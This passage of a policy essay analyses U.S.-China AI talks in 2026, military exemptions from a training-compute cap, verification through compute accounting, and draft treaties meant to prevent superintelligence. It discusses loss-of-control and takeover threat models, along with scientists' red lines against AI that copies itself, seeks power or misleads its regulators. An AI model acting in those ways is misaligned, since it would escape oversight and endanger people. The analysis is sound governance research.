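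A government that reports an AI incident through a U.S.-China channel gives up some secrecy, because it has to admit that something went wrong. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends making reporting voluntary, with "no enforceable commitments", and leaving hostile acts by states to be handled elsewhere. Earlier channels give some reason to doubt that governments would use this one. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

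Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement addresses the danger that a machine could start or widen a war. If it is binding, neither side may launch a major operation without human involvement, but both may still use AI for many other military purposes. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

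| Understanding | Danger it addresses | What the governments gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | A machine starting a nuclear war | An option neither was known to want |
| Protocol, May 2026 | Terrorists and criminals using powerful models | Nothing that either has disclosed |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accidents, and accidents mistaken for attacks | Some secrecy, if they report incidents |
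| Military understanding, November 2026 | A major military action without a human decision | Fully autonomous major operations, if it binds |

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Most of the known topics for their meeting concern trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. The G20 is unlikely to produce limits on AI. The United States has asked it not to govern the technology, and had cut back the summit's agenda by July, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. Anything new on AI would more likely come from the presidents' meeting.

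### "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI

The White House calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but Trump and his officials use the term for AI in general, so the forum is not a negotiation about the most extreme of the four dangers. When Bessent talks about military decisions "that SI makes", he means any AI that an army might use, including systems it already has.

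The White House says both countries agreed to use the new term. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi, describing the same summit, said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). China's announcement in May also used the term "AI". The forum's name is therefore not evidence that either government fears superintelligence in the researchers' sense, or even that they are discussing it.

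### What Washington wants from the talks

In May, Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. He didn't think there would be any talks if China were leading. He planned to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

A training cap fits badly with that plan, because it would let Chinese companies narrow the American lead that Bessent thinks makes the talks possible. He would presumably more readily accept rules that both countries could follow without changing the size of that lead.

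Trump has shown even less interest in limits. Shortly before the September summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). Earlier that month he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow down (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Around the time of the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

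His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An international body that inspected data centres would almost certainly fit that description. A cap that the two governments checked between themselves might not, but nobody in the administration has proposed one.

U.S. senators whom Semafor asked about the talks in May were divided, but not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected it to use the talks to steal intellectual property.

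Bessent's agenda has grown since the spring. In November he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These topics are much closer to the risk of losing control of AI than a protocol about terrorists is. But after Shenzhen he also said that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That same week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

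According to Asia Times (2026), state media and other commentators in China said instead that Washington had asked for the AI discussions because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side can therefore tell its public that the other is negotiating from weakness, which makes the talks easier to defend at home. But it also makes a concession look like a mistake, because a side that believes it is winning only needs to wait.

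### What China says it fears

China's government has addressed loss of control over AI in official documents for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to keep AI under human control and countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also opposes blocs that hold back other countries' AI. In 2025 TC260 added the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles of its safety framework.

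China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls on governments to assess risks, sort AI systems into tiers and share information about threats. It proposes no limit on training compute, but calls for faster construction of data centres and computing capacity, and for help to poorer countries that want them. A government could favour all of this and still accept a cap on the largest training runs, since most data centres would never come near it, but the plan treats computing power mainly as something to expand.

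Xiao reports that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to safety. Xi urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". He repeated the point about human control in Washington in September, where Trump said nothing comparable.

It is hard to judge how much weight to give this. Chinese officials have long called for technology that is "secure and controllable", which can mean that the state supervises it or that foreigners can't cut off the supply. A leader who says that AI must stay under human control could be thinking mostly of censorship and chips. TC260's warning that AI might try to seize control from humans is much more specific, but it comes from a standards committee. Xiao adds that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue by September, which left Washington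 to shape most of it.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Many Americans justify racing by saying that China is racing too. Some Chinese companies are certainly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public, though Xiao notes that they stressed long-term development, safety testing and responsible release.

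The Chinese state's priorities look different. Its main AI programme, "AI Plus", aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices. The headline adoption targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The American plan of the same summer had "Winning the Race" in its title. A government can pursue adoption and superintelligence at once, but it would be odd to set public targets only for adoption if it thought superintelligence would soon be decisive.

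China's chip purchases also suggest that Beijing does not expect superintelligence to arrive within a couple of years and let the winner dominate. If it did, it would surely tell its companies to buy every chip they could. By May 2026 the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can get under licence. In November Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind. But orders may be low because Beijing distrusts American hardware or wants to guarantee customers for Huawei. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, at least until the latest restrictions. And Bessent has an interest in making American chip policy look successful.

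Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but not pursuing a national race to superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need many chips, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. China's approach could change quickly if its leaders came to share the beliefs of some Chinese companies' founders, or concluded that Washington was close to a decisive lead.

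If Beijing thinks superintelligence is far off, it gives up little by promising not to build it. But it would also see little reason to admit American inspectors, or to hold back useful models, to prevent something it doesn't expect. And even if China isn't racing, that hardly improves the chances of a cap as long as Washington believes it is.

### What scientists from both countries have agreed

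Scientists have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross those four lines.

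Most of that list concerns AI that its operators can't control, and only the item on weapons is mainly about human attackers. But these are limits on capabilities, so a signatory might prefer to enforce them by testing models, and many signatories would probably accept a compute limit only as a backstop.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers in the West, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Some eminent people in China and the West therefore support prohibiting the same capability, though people who sign such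 statements aren't a representative sample of their profession. The statement sets no compute limit, so its supporters could disagree about which training runs to forbid.

Three American policy specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, went to Shanghai and Beijing for six days in April 2026 to argue that loss of control of AI is a shared danger. They spoke with researchers, officials and people from industry, and report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured dialogue. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed listing early warning signs and watching for them, as intelligence agencies do. The paper includes almost nothing of what the Chinese side said. It is good evidence that people in China will discuss loss of control, but not that they fear it as much as the visitors do.

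Other unofficial talks have produced more general statements. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American and a Chinese delegation agreed in October 2025 that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", and both sides see AI as a core source of future competitiveness. A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said such dialogues take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

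### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared what China and the United States tell their own people about AI. They left out international declarations, which may exaggerate how much countries agree because countries write them for each other. In April 2024, they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

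Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between American and Chinese documents on only two risks, both rather ordinary: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how AI works. Overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate. Within that category, they found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the American documents mentioned them more. The two countries also think about these weapons risks differently. One Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The American approach was to ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could find on the internet.

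Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but they called the subject "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S." This is the best available evidence that, at least in early 2024, the shared fear in official and company documents was of weapons rather than runaway AI.

There was less agreement on remedies than on risks, and the results on remedies are less favorable to a training cap. Agreement was moderate on testing models, licensing them and auditing their developers, but weak on "input controls". A training cap falls in that category, which covers rules on data and computing power in the classification the paper adapted.

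Two authors graded each overlap in the study and settled disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how consistent their grades were. For the American position, the study relies heavily on Biden's now-defunct executive order. Its documents also predate the second version of TC260's framework and the incidents of 2026, so Chinese concern about loss of control has probably grown. Repeating the exercise with current documents might well show the two countries closer on loss of control and further apart on regulation.

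### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that Americans are more willing than their president to halt work on superhuman AI. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults on the subject. Sixty-four per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the survey's wording favours its position, since few people would choose to build something dangerous before anyone had shown it was safe. The result is weak evidence of how many would give up better medicines or a lead over China.

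The closest Chinese equivalent is an older, smaller survey. In 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people in China about an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. About 27 per cent supported the pause, while more than 90 per cent supported a framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model.

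Chinese people are also more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

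No poll seems to have asked the American and Chinese publics the same question about a limit on training. Such a poll might not matter much, because Chinese leaders don't face national elections and American voters rarely choose a president based on arms control.

### Why terrorists came before loss of control

The scientists' red lines mostly concern control of AI, yet the first AI agreement of Trump's second term was about terrorists and criminals. Part of the explanation is that many Chinese foreign policy specialists rank the dangers much as the governments do, not as the scientists do. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and puts malfunctioning AI second. Her colleagues at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argue that neither country benefits if small groups can do biological work that once required a state laboratory.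 An expert named Teng, quoted in China Daily, would limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors, but he would also include safety testing of models.

Officials also seem to have negotiated about whatever had most recently gone wrong. When Bessent spoke in May, Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks fix theirs. He would naturally have worried about who else might get such a model. The break-in at Hugging Face came two months later, and by September he was negotiating a channel for incidents.

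Xiao describes another problem, which she calls an "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand the most advanced models work mainly in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments have the power to make agreements. Ministers can easily understand the threat of a terrorist with a pathogen, but to accept that a company might lose control of its own model, they have to trust a technical argument that other experts dispute.

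Agreeing on terrorism is probably also easier than agreeing on loss of control because terrorists are outsiders, so neither government admits fault by opposing them. A government that signs an agreement on loss of control implies that its own companies may be the danger, and the other side can then ask for proof that they aren't.

### Easy, free or not believed

There are at least three ways to read this record, and they lead to different expectations about a cap.

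The list of dangers has grown since May, from terrorists to accidents and then to military AI, but no agreement so far has required much of either government. The hopeful reading is that the governments started with the easiest item and will work up to harder ones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from experience that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers both sides something useful. But if the governments were working towards a cap, each agreement would probably require a little more of them than the last.

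A more cynical reading is that the two governments will agree to anything that requires no concessions. This explains all four understandings, and also why Washington could tighten chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and settling them would require at least one side to make concessions.

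But the ease of making a commitment doesn't fully explain what the two governments have agreed to. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress proposed that the two presidents jointly state that losing control of AI would be a disaster for everyone. That statement would also have required almost nothing of either government, yet the White House's announcements after the summit didn't include one like it. The statement may have been a political risk for Trump, because his opponents could quote it whenever he refused to regulate American companies.

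The other possible answer is that leaders don't believe in the larger risk. Trump's remarks fit this but don't prove it, because "Whoever wins with AI wins" shows that he values winning highly but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

His administration is also aware of the danger. Kelly and colleagues cite an April Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. So officials were already watching for loss of control when they announced a protocol about non-state actors. This suggests that some people in Washington take the risk seriously, though those who monitor a risk often don't decide what to sacrifice to reduce it.

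Xi's position is harder to judge. He talks about human control of AI more than Trump does, but he has not offered to give anything up for it, and the country that is behind usually has more to gain from asking for restraint.

The governments seem to have signed what they did mainly because it required them to give up little or nothing. Doubt about the larger risk plausibly explains what they left out. The hopeful reading could still be right, because six months is a short time in arms control and the 2024 nuclear statement alone took more than a year. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November would be a useful early test. If each government only hands over documents that it would have published anyway, it will still have given up nothing. But if either lets the other see, before release, how a new model performed on dangerous tasks, it will have given up a real secret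 because of a shared fear, which neither has yet done.

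## Military and intelligence exemptions

Negotiators would have to decide whether a training cap binds the governments that sign it or only their companies. Lawmakers who regulate AI have mostly exempted armies and intelligence agencies. A similar exemption in a training cap could be nearly harmless or could defeat the cap's purpose, depending on which danger the cap is meant to prevent.

### What an exempt project does to each danger

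A cap meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists could allow larger military models, provided the weights stayed on classified machines. Armies don't want to help terrorists, and the cap would still stop companies from training models that they might publish or lose. But military secrets sometimes leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and within a month attackers had used one of them in WannaCry, which locked computers across the British health service. Insiders are also a risk. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist in the US Army's biodefence programme.

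If the cap targets loss of control, an exempt project poses the same danger that the cap is meant to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten projects each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through loss of control, for a combined chance of about 40 per cent. A cap that stopped eight companies and exempted one military project in each of two countries would reduce the combined chance to about 10 per cent. But the two projects might then absorb the companies' chips and engineers and race each other in secret, with no outside evaluators. If that raised the risk from each to 20 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 36 per cent.

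A single exempt project that built superintelligence could cause the outcome every other party had made concessions to avoid. It would make little difference to a rival state whether the system had escaped its owners or was obeying them.

Automated AI research is a slightly different case, because a cap on companies would help the exempt project. A government seeking a lead would pursue it through that project, which could rent idle commercial chips and hire unemployed researchers. The lead might also last longer than it would today, since a secret project publishes nothing and sells no model for rivals to distil.

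### What current laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private firm. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, negotiators settled this in the final stages of their talks. The official reasons, given in *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs military activity. In July 2026, the EU amended other paragraphs of the article containing the exclusion through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union, but did not change the exclusion itself.

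The word "exclusively" keeps a model with both civilian and military customers under the Act, at least for its civilian business. A defence ministry that trained its own model would be exempt when it put the model to military use. It would also be exempt during development, because the Act doesn't cover research and development before release, according to the European Commission. A training cap with the same wording would let a state exempt any run by declaring an exempt purpose for it.

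The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, exempts national security and national defence on different terms. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all and sets no such conditions on it.

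President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 has no military exemption because it limits nobody's training. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly authorises no licensing requirement. An American security agency helps to run the scheme, and Chinese officials might well see the early access as a military advantage.

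### Why armies want to keep their models

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A general who has fought at that speed will be reluctant to give up the next model while a rival might be training one. The war also gives a reason for restraint, because one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

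Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to find out how an army used a model if the model's own developer can't.

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from the companies that a cap would restrict. In 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites these awards as a sign of the Pentagon's interest in military AI. It also cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore doubt that civilian and military projects are separate, even if Washington separates them in good faith.

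The line is hard to draw because a general model has no single purpose. A model that can be used to plan a division's fuel supply can also be used to plan how to cut off the enemy's. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions does not rule out either use. An exemption could also undermine the civilian cap. If an army trained a model above the cap and let a contractor distil it, the contractor could sell a much smaller model that was within the limit and had many of the same abilities.

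### Exemptions in older treaties

Older arms treaties also have exemptions, and the better ones come with conditions. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. It must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it has withdrawn and promise not to use the uranium in a weapon. The agency can't demand classified details of the submarine. Some naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so a state could use the exemption to hide material for a bomb. Australia has been negotiating such an arrangement for the submarines it plans to get from the United States and Britain, and China has objected repeatedly.

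The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, for protection against chemical weapons, and for military uses that don't rely on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel. The types and quantities must fit the stated purpose. Each state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, which is enough to test gas masks but too little to equip an army. Inspectors visit the places that make these chemicals.

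The Biological Weapons Convention is looser. It permits germs and toxins in quantities justified by protective or other peaceful purposes, but it sets no numerical limit and provides no inspectors. In 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which American officials defended as research into protection. A rival observing from outside could hardly have told whether the work was for protection or for a weapon.

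Copying the one-tonne limit by allowing each army a single run of a fixed size above the cap would help only if that run were too small to produce the target danger. An army could copy the model from one exempt run as often as it liked, whereas a tonne of nerve agent runs out. If the exempt run were small enough to be safe, the negotiators could have set the cap at that size for everyone.

### A draft that binds the state

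The draft by Scher and colleagues contains no military exemption from its training ban. Each state promises not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft allows exceptions, even above the limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A joint technical body grants these exceptions, and either Washington or Beijing can veto its decisions, so neither can exempt itself.

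Militaries would find the rules hard to accept even for permitted work. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, after they reviewed the training code and data. Chinese officials reviewing a Pentagon project could see classified files and presumably remember what they read, even though inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices.

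The agreement would accommodate secrecy by changing how inspectors check the chips. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept but concede that it might look unfair. If no method gave enough assurance, the site would have to switch its chips off.

One clause in the draft could reintroduce an exemption for military sites. It requires every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China, to consent to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either country could therefore block a visit to its own base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The draft would still let the American and Chinese governments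 use spies and whistleblowers, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that spying may not work at military facilities.

### Measuring a run without seeing it

Inspectors don't need to know what a military computer is working on if they can show that it isn't doing a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a site logs what its chips do and inspectors check some of the entries, for instance by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The site then shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a training run above the cap.

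How much an army could keep secret depends heavily on the cap. Take a site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent efficiency. Each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and the site has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year:

| Cap (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the year's work that could stay secret | Time for 128 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
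| 10^24 | 0.7 million | 0.8% | 7 months |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 8% | 6 years |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 79% | 62 years |

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the site could hide almost four-fifths of its work and still prove that it hadn't broken the agreement that year. Under the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent of its work. A country's military sites would have to share one allowance for secret work, because several could contribute to one training run. With ten such sites, each could keep only about 8 per cent of its work secret under the 10^26 cap. The allowance would shrink further if inspectors assumed, as they probably should, that a cheat would use its chips more efficiently.

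The last column of the table covers a second method, limiting the connections between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables without looking at what the chips were computing. An army could run its logistics and targeting models on such groups, but a single group would take decades to reach 10^26 FLOP.

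Neither method is ready to use against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", and they expect better methods of distributed training to make cheating easier. The slow links would also have to stay slow when no inspector was present. Both methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. To find other sites, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, and an army that wanted a secret site would try to divert some chips before anyone counted them.

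### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it got AI strong enough to threaten their survival, since a frightened rival might otherwise attack first. An exempt military project would create the same fear, so their measures could be conditions for an exemption, although they don't propose using them that way.

Some of the measures would change American procedure. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop placing weapons developed with AI in its most secretive category of programme, so that more members of Congress would know about them. Congress could insist that presidents consult it before a first strike, including one disguised as covert action.

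These measures would do little against a president determined to use the advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate others has even more reason than a peaceful one to appear harmless until it is strong enough. It will make any upfront sacrifice needed to look peaceful, so the sacrifice is not evidence of its intentions. A penalty for breaking the promise works better in theory, but it must be larger than the gain from domination. A state's intentions can also change when a new president takes office or when it gains the power to dominate.

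Patell and Guest also offer more speculative ideas for making the penalty large enough to deter cheating, or making an attack impossible. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Or it could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, though each side would then try to fool the sensors. A weapon that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

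Partial reassurance may still be useful because rivals are uncertain too. Suppose China thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage. Together these give a 39 per cent chance of domination. If domination would cost China 200, the expected loss is 78, and a preventive war costing 60 looks worthwhile. If American promises reduced the last figure from 80 to 50 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 49 and China would do better to wait. (The numbers are invented, but the logic follows Patell and Guest's model.)

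Reassurance addresses what a government might choose to do with its AI. A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty is worthless if the government loses control of the AI. Writing the promise into a model's instructions doesn't solve this, because developers can't yet make models follow instructions reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that teaches them to. Reassurance could therefore make an exemption more tolerable to a rival that fears American dominance, but not to one that mainly fears an accident.

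### The price of a signature

The practical case for exemptions is that governments rarely agree to give up something their armies are using. The 1963 test ban exempted underground tests and still removed most of the fallout. Companies do nearly all known frontier training, and Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet. A cap that exempted armies would therefore stop almost every run it was meant to stop, at least in its first year.

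The exemption would then give each government a reason to build what it had exempted. Each would know that the other was free to train in secret and would have to assume that it was. Two governments in an assurance game would lose their grounds for trusting each other to hold back. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even under a treaty that banned it, and an exemption would let governments expand secret AI training without breaking the agreement.

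Much of this disagreement disappears if the agreement exempts military use of AI but still applies the cap to models that armies train. An army could then run any legal model in secret, adapt it with classified data within the cap, and connect it to any weapon. It would give up only larger models, as would its rival. That is still a real sacrifice, which generals would accept only if they trusted the checks on the other side's bases, but it is much smaller than the sacrifice a ban on military AI would require. This is probably the widest exemption that leaves a cap worth signing if the cap is aimed at loss of control, automated research or superintelligence. A cap aimed only at terrorists could also exempt models that armies train, provided the armies kept the weights secure.

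Even an exemption worded identically for both sides would favour the United States, which has about seven times as much AI compute as China. An American military project could take over commercial data centres on a scale that China couldn't match. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand a limit on the size of exempt training runs, which Washington would be unlikely to grant while it was ahead.

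## Draft agreements and the dangers they name

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest detailed proposal for limiting AI training, and it would bind armies as well as companies. They wrote it to prevent superintelligence and would accept large sacrifices to do so. Other proposals address dangers that more governments already worry about, and would require much less.

### A ban on the road to superintelligence

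The draft opens with the signatories "alarmed" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the parties would treat any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that crossed a limit couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless.

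The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public. Only runs below 10^22 FLOP would be exempt from approval and monitoring.

This limit would stop Chinese companies as well as American ones, which a cap at 10^26 FLOP would not. China's DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

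Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which is correct if the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40 per cent efficiency, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

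Limits on chips alone wouldn't work for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, after about two and a half years one chip could do the work of 16. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A method outside present techniques might need almost no AI chips.

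The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI, and developers of mid-sized models could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think states could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and spy on one another. They may find the research limits harder to accept than the limits on chips, because they would have to tell their own scientists what they may not study.

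The case for signing is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade both powers to stop. In the game described earlier, where a catastrophe was ten times as bad as falling behind, restraint became the better choice at exactly 10 per cent. If leaders thought extinction was a hundred times as bad as falling behind, 1 per cent would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but they expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger.

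Other parts of the draft would make it easier for two powers that distrust each other to join. Each could use its own intelligence services to check the other, and each would have a veto on a two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a parallel version with the same training thresholds. Its council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted. Both therefore have more reason to join the two-member version, though other countries have less.

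### A slowdown that keeps training

Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project expects even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade and restart the race. Its alternative is Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues think superintelligence would create five major problems, of which they stress loss of control and the concentration of power in very few hands.

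In the Plan A scenario, several shocks like the release of Anthropic's Mythos convince the US government that it can't control the race alone, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. Washington then proposes joint rules to China, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029. All new training worldwide then stops while governments declare their chips and negotiate, according to an unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*.

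Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop again because AI has reached the level of the best human experts. They use those systems to work out how to control smarter AI, and the second pause can last indefinitely if nobody succeeds. Plan A halts training at first but sets no lasting limit on training compute.

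Every frontier company would have to publish its algorithms. Companies would then have little reason to race for discoveries, because their rivals could read them, and outsiders could see whether a company was taking risks. The companies would keep their weights private, partly because terrorists could strip the safeguards from a published model. A secret project could also start from published weights, and the AI Futures Project thinks the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence might take only two months.

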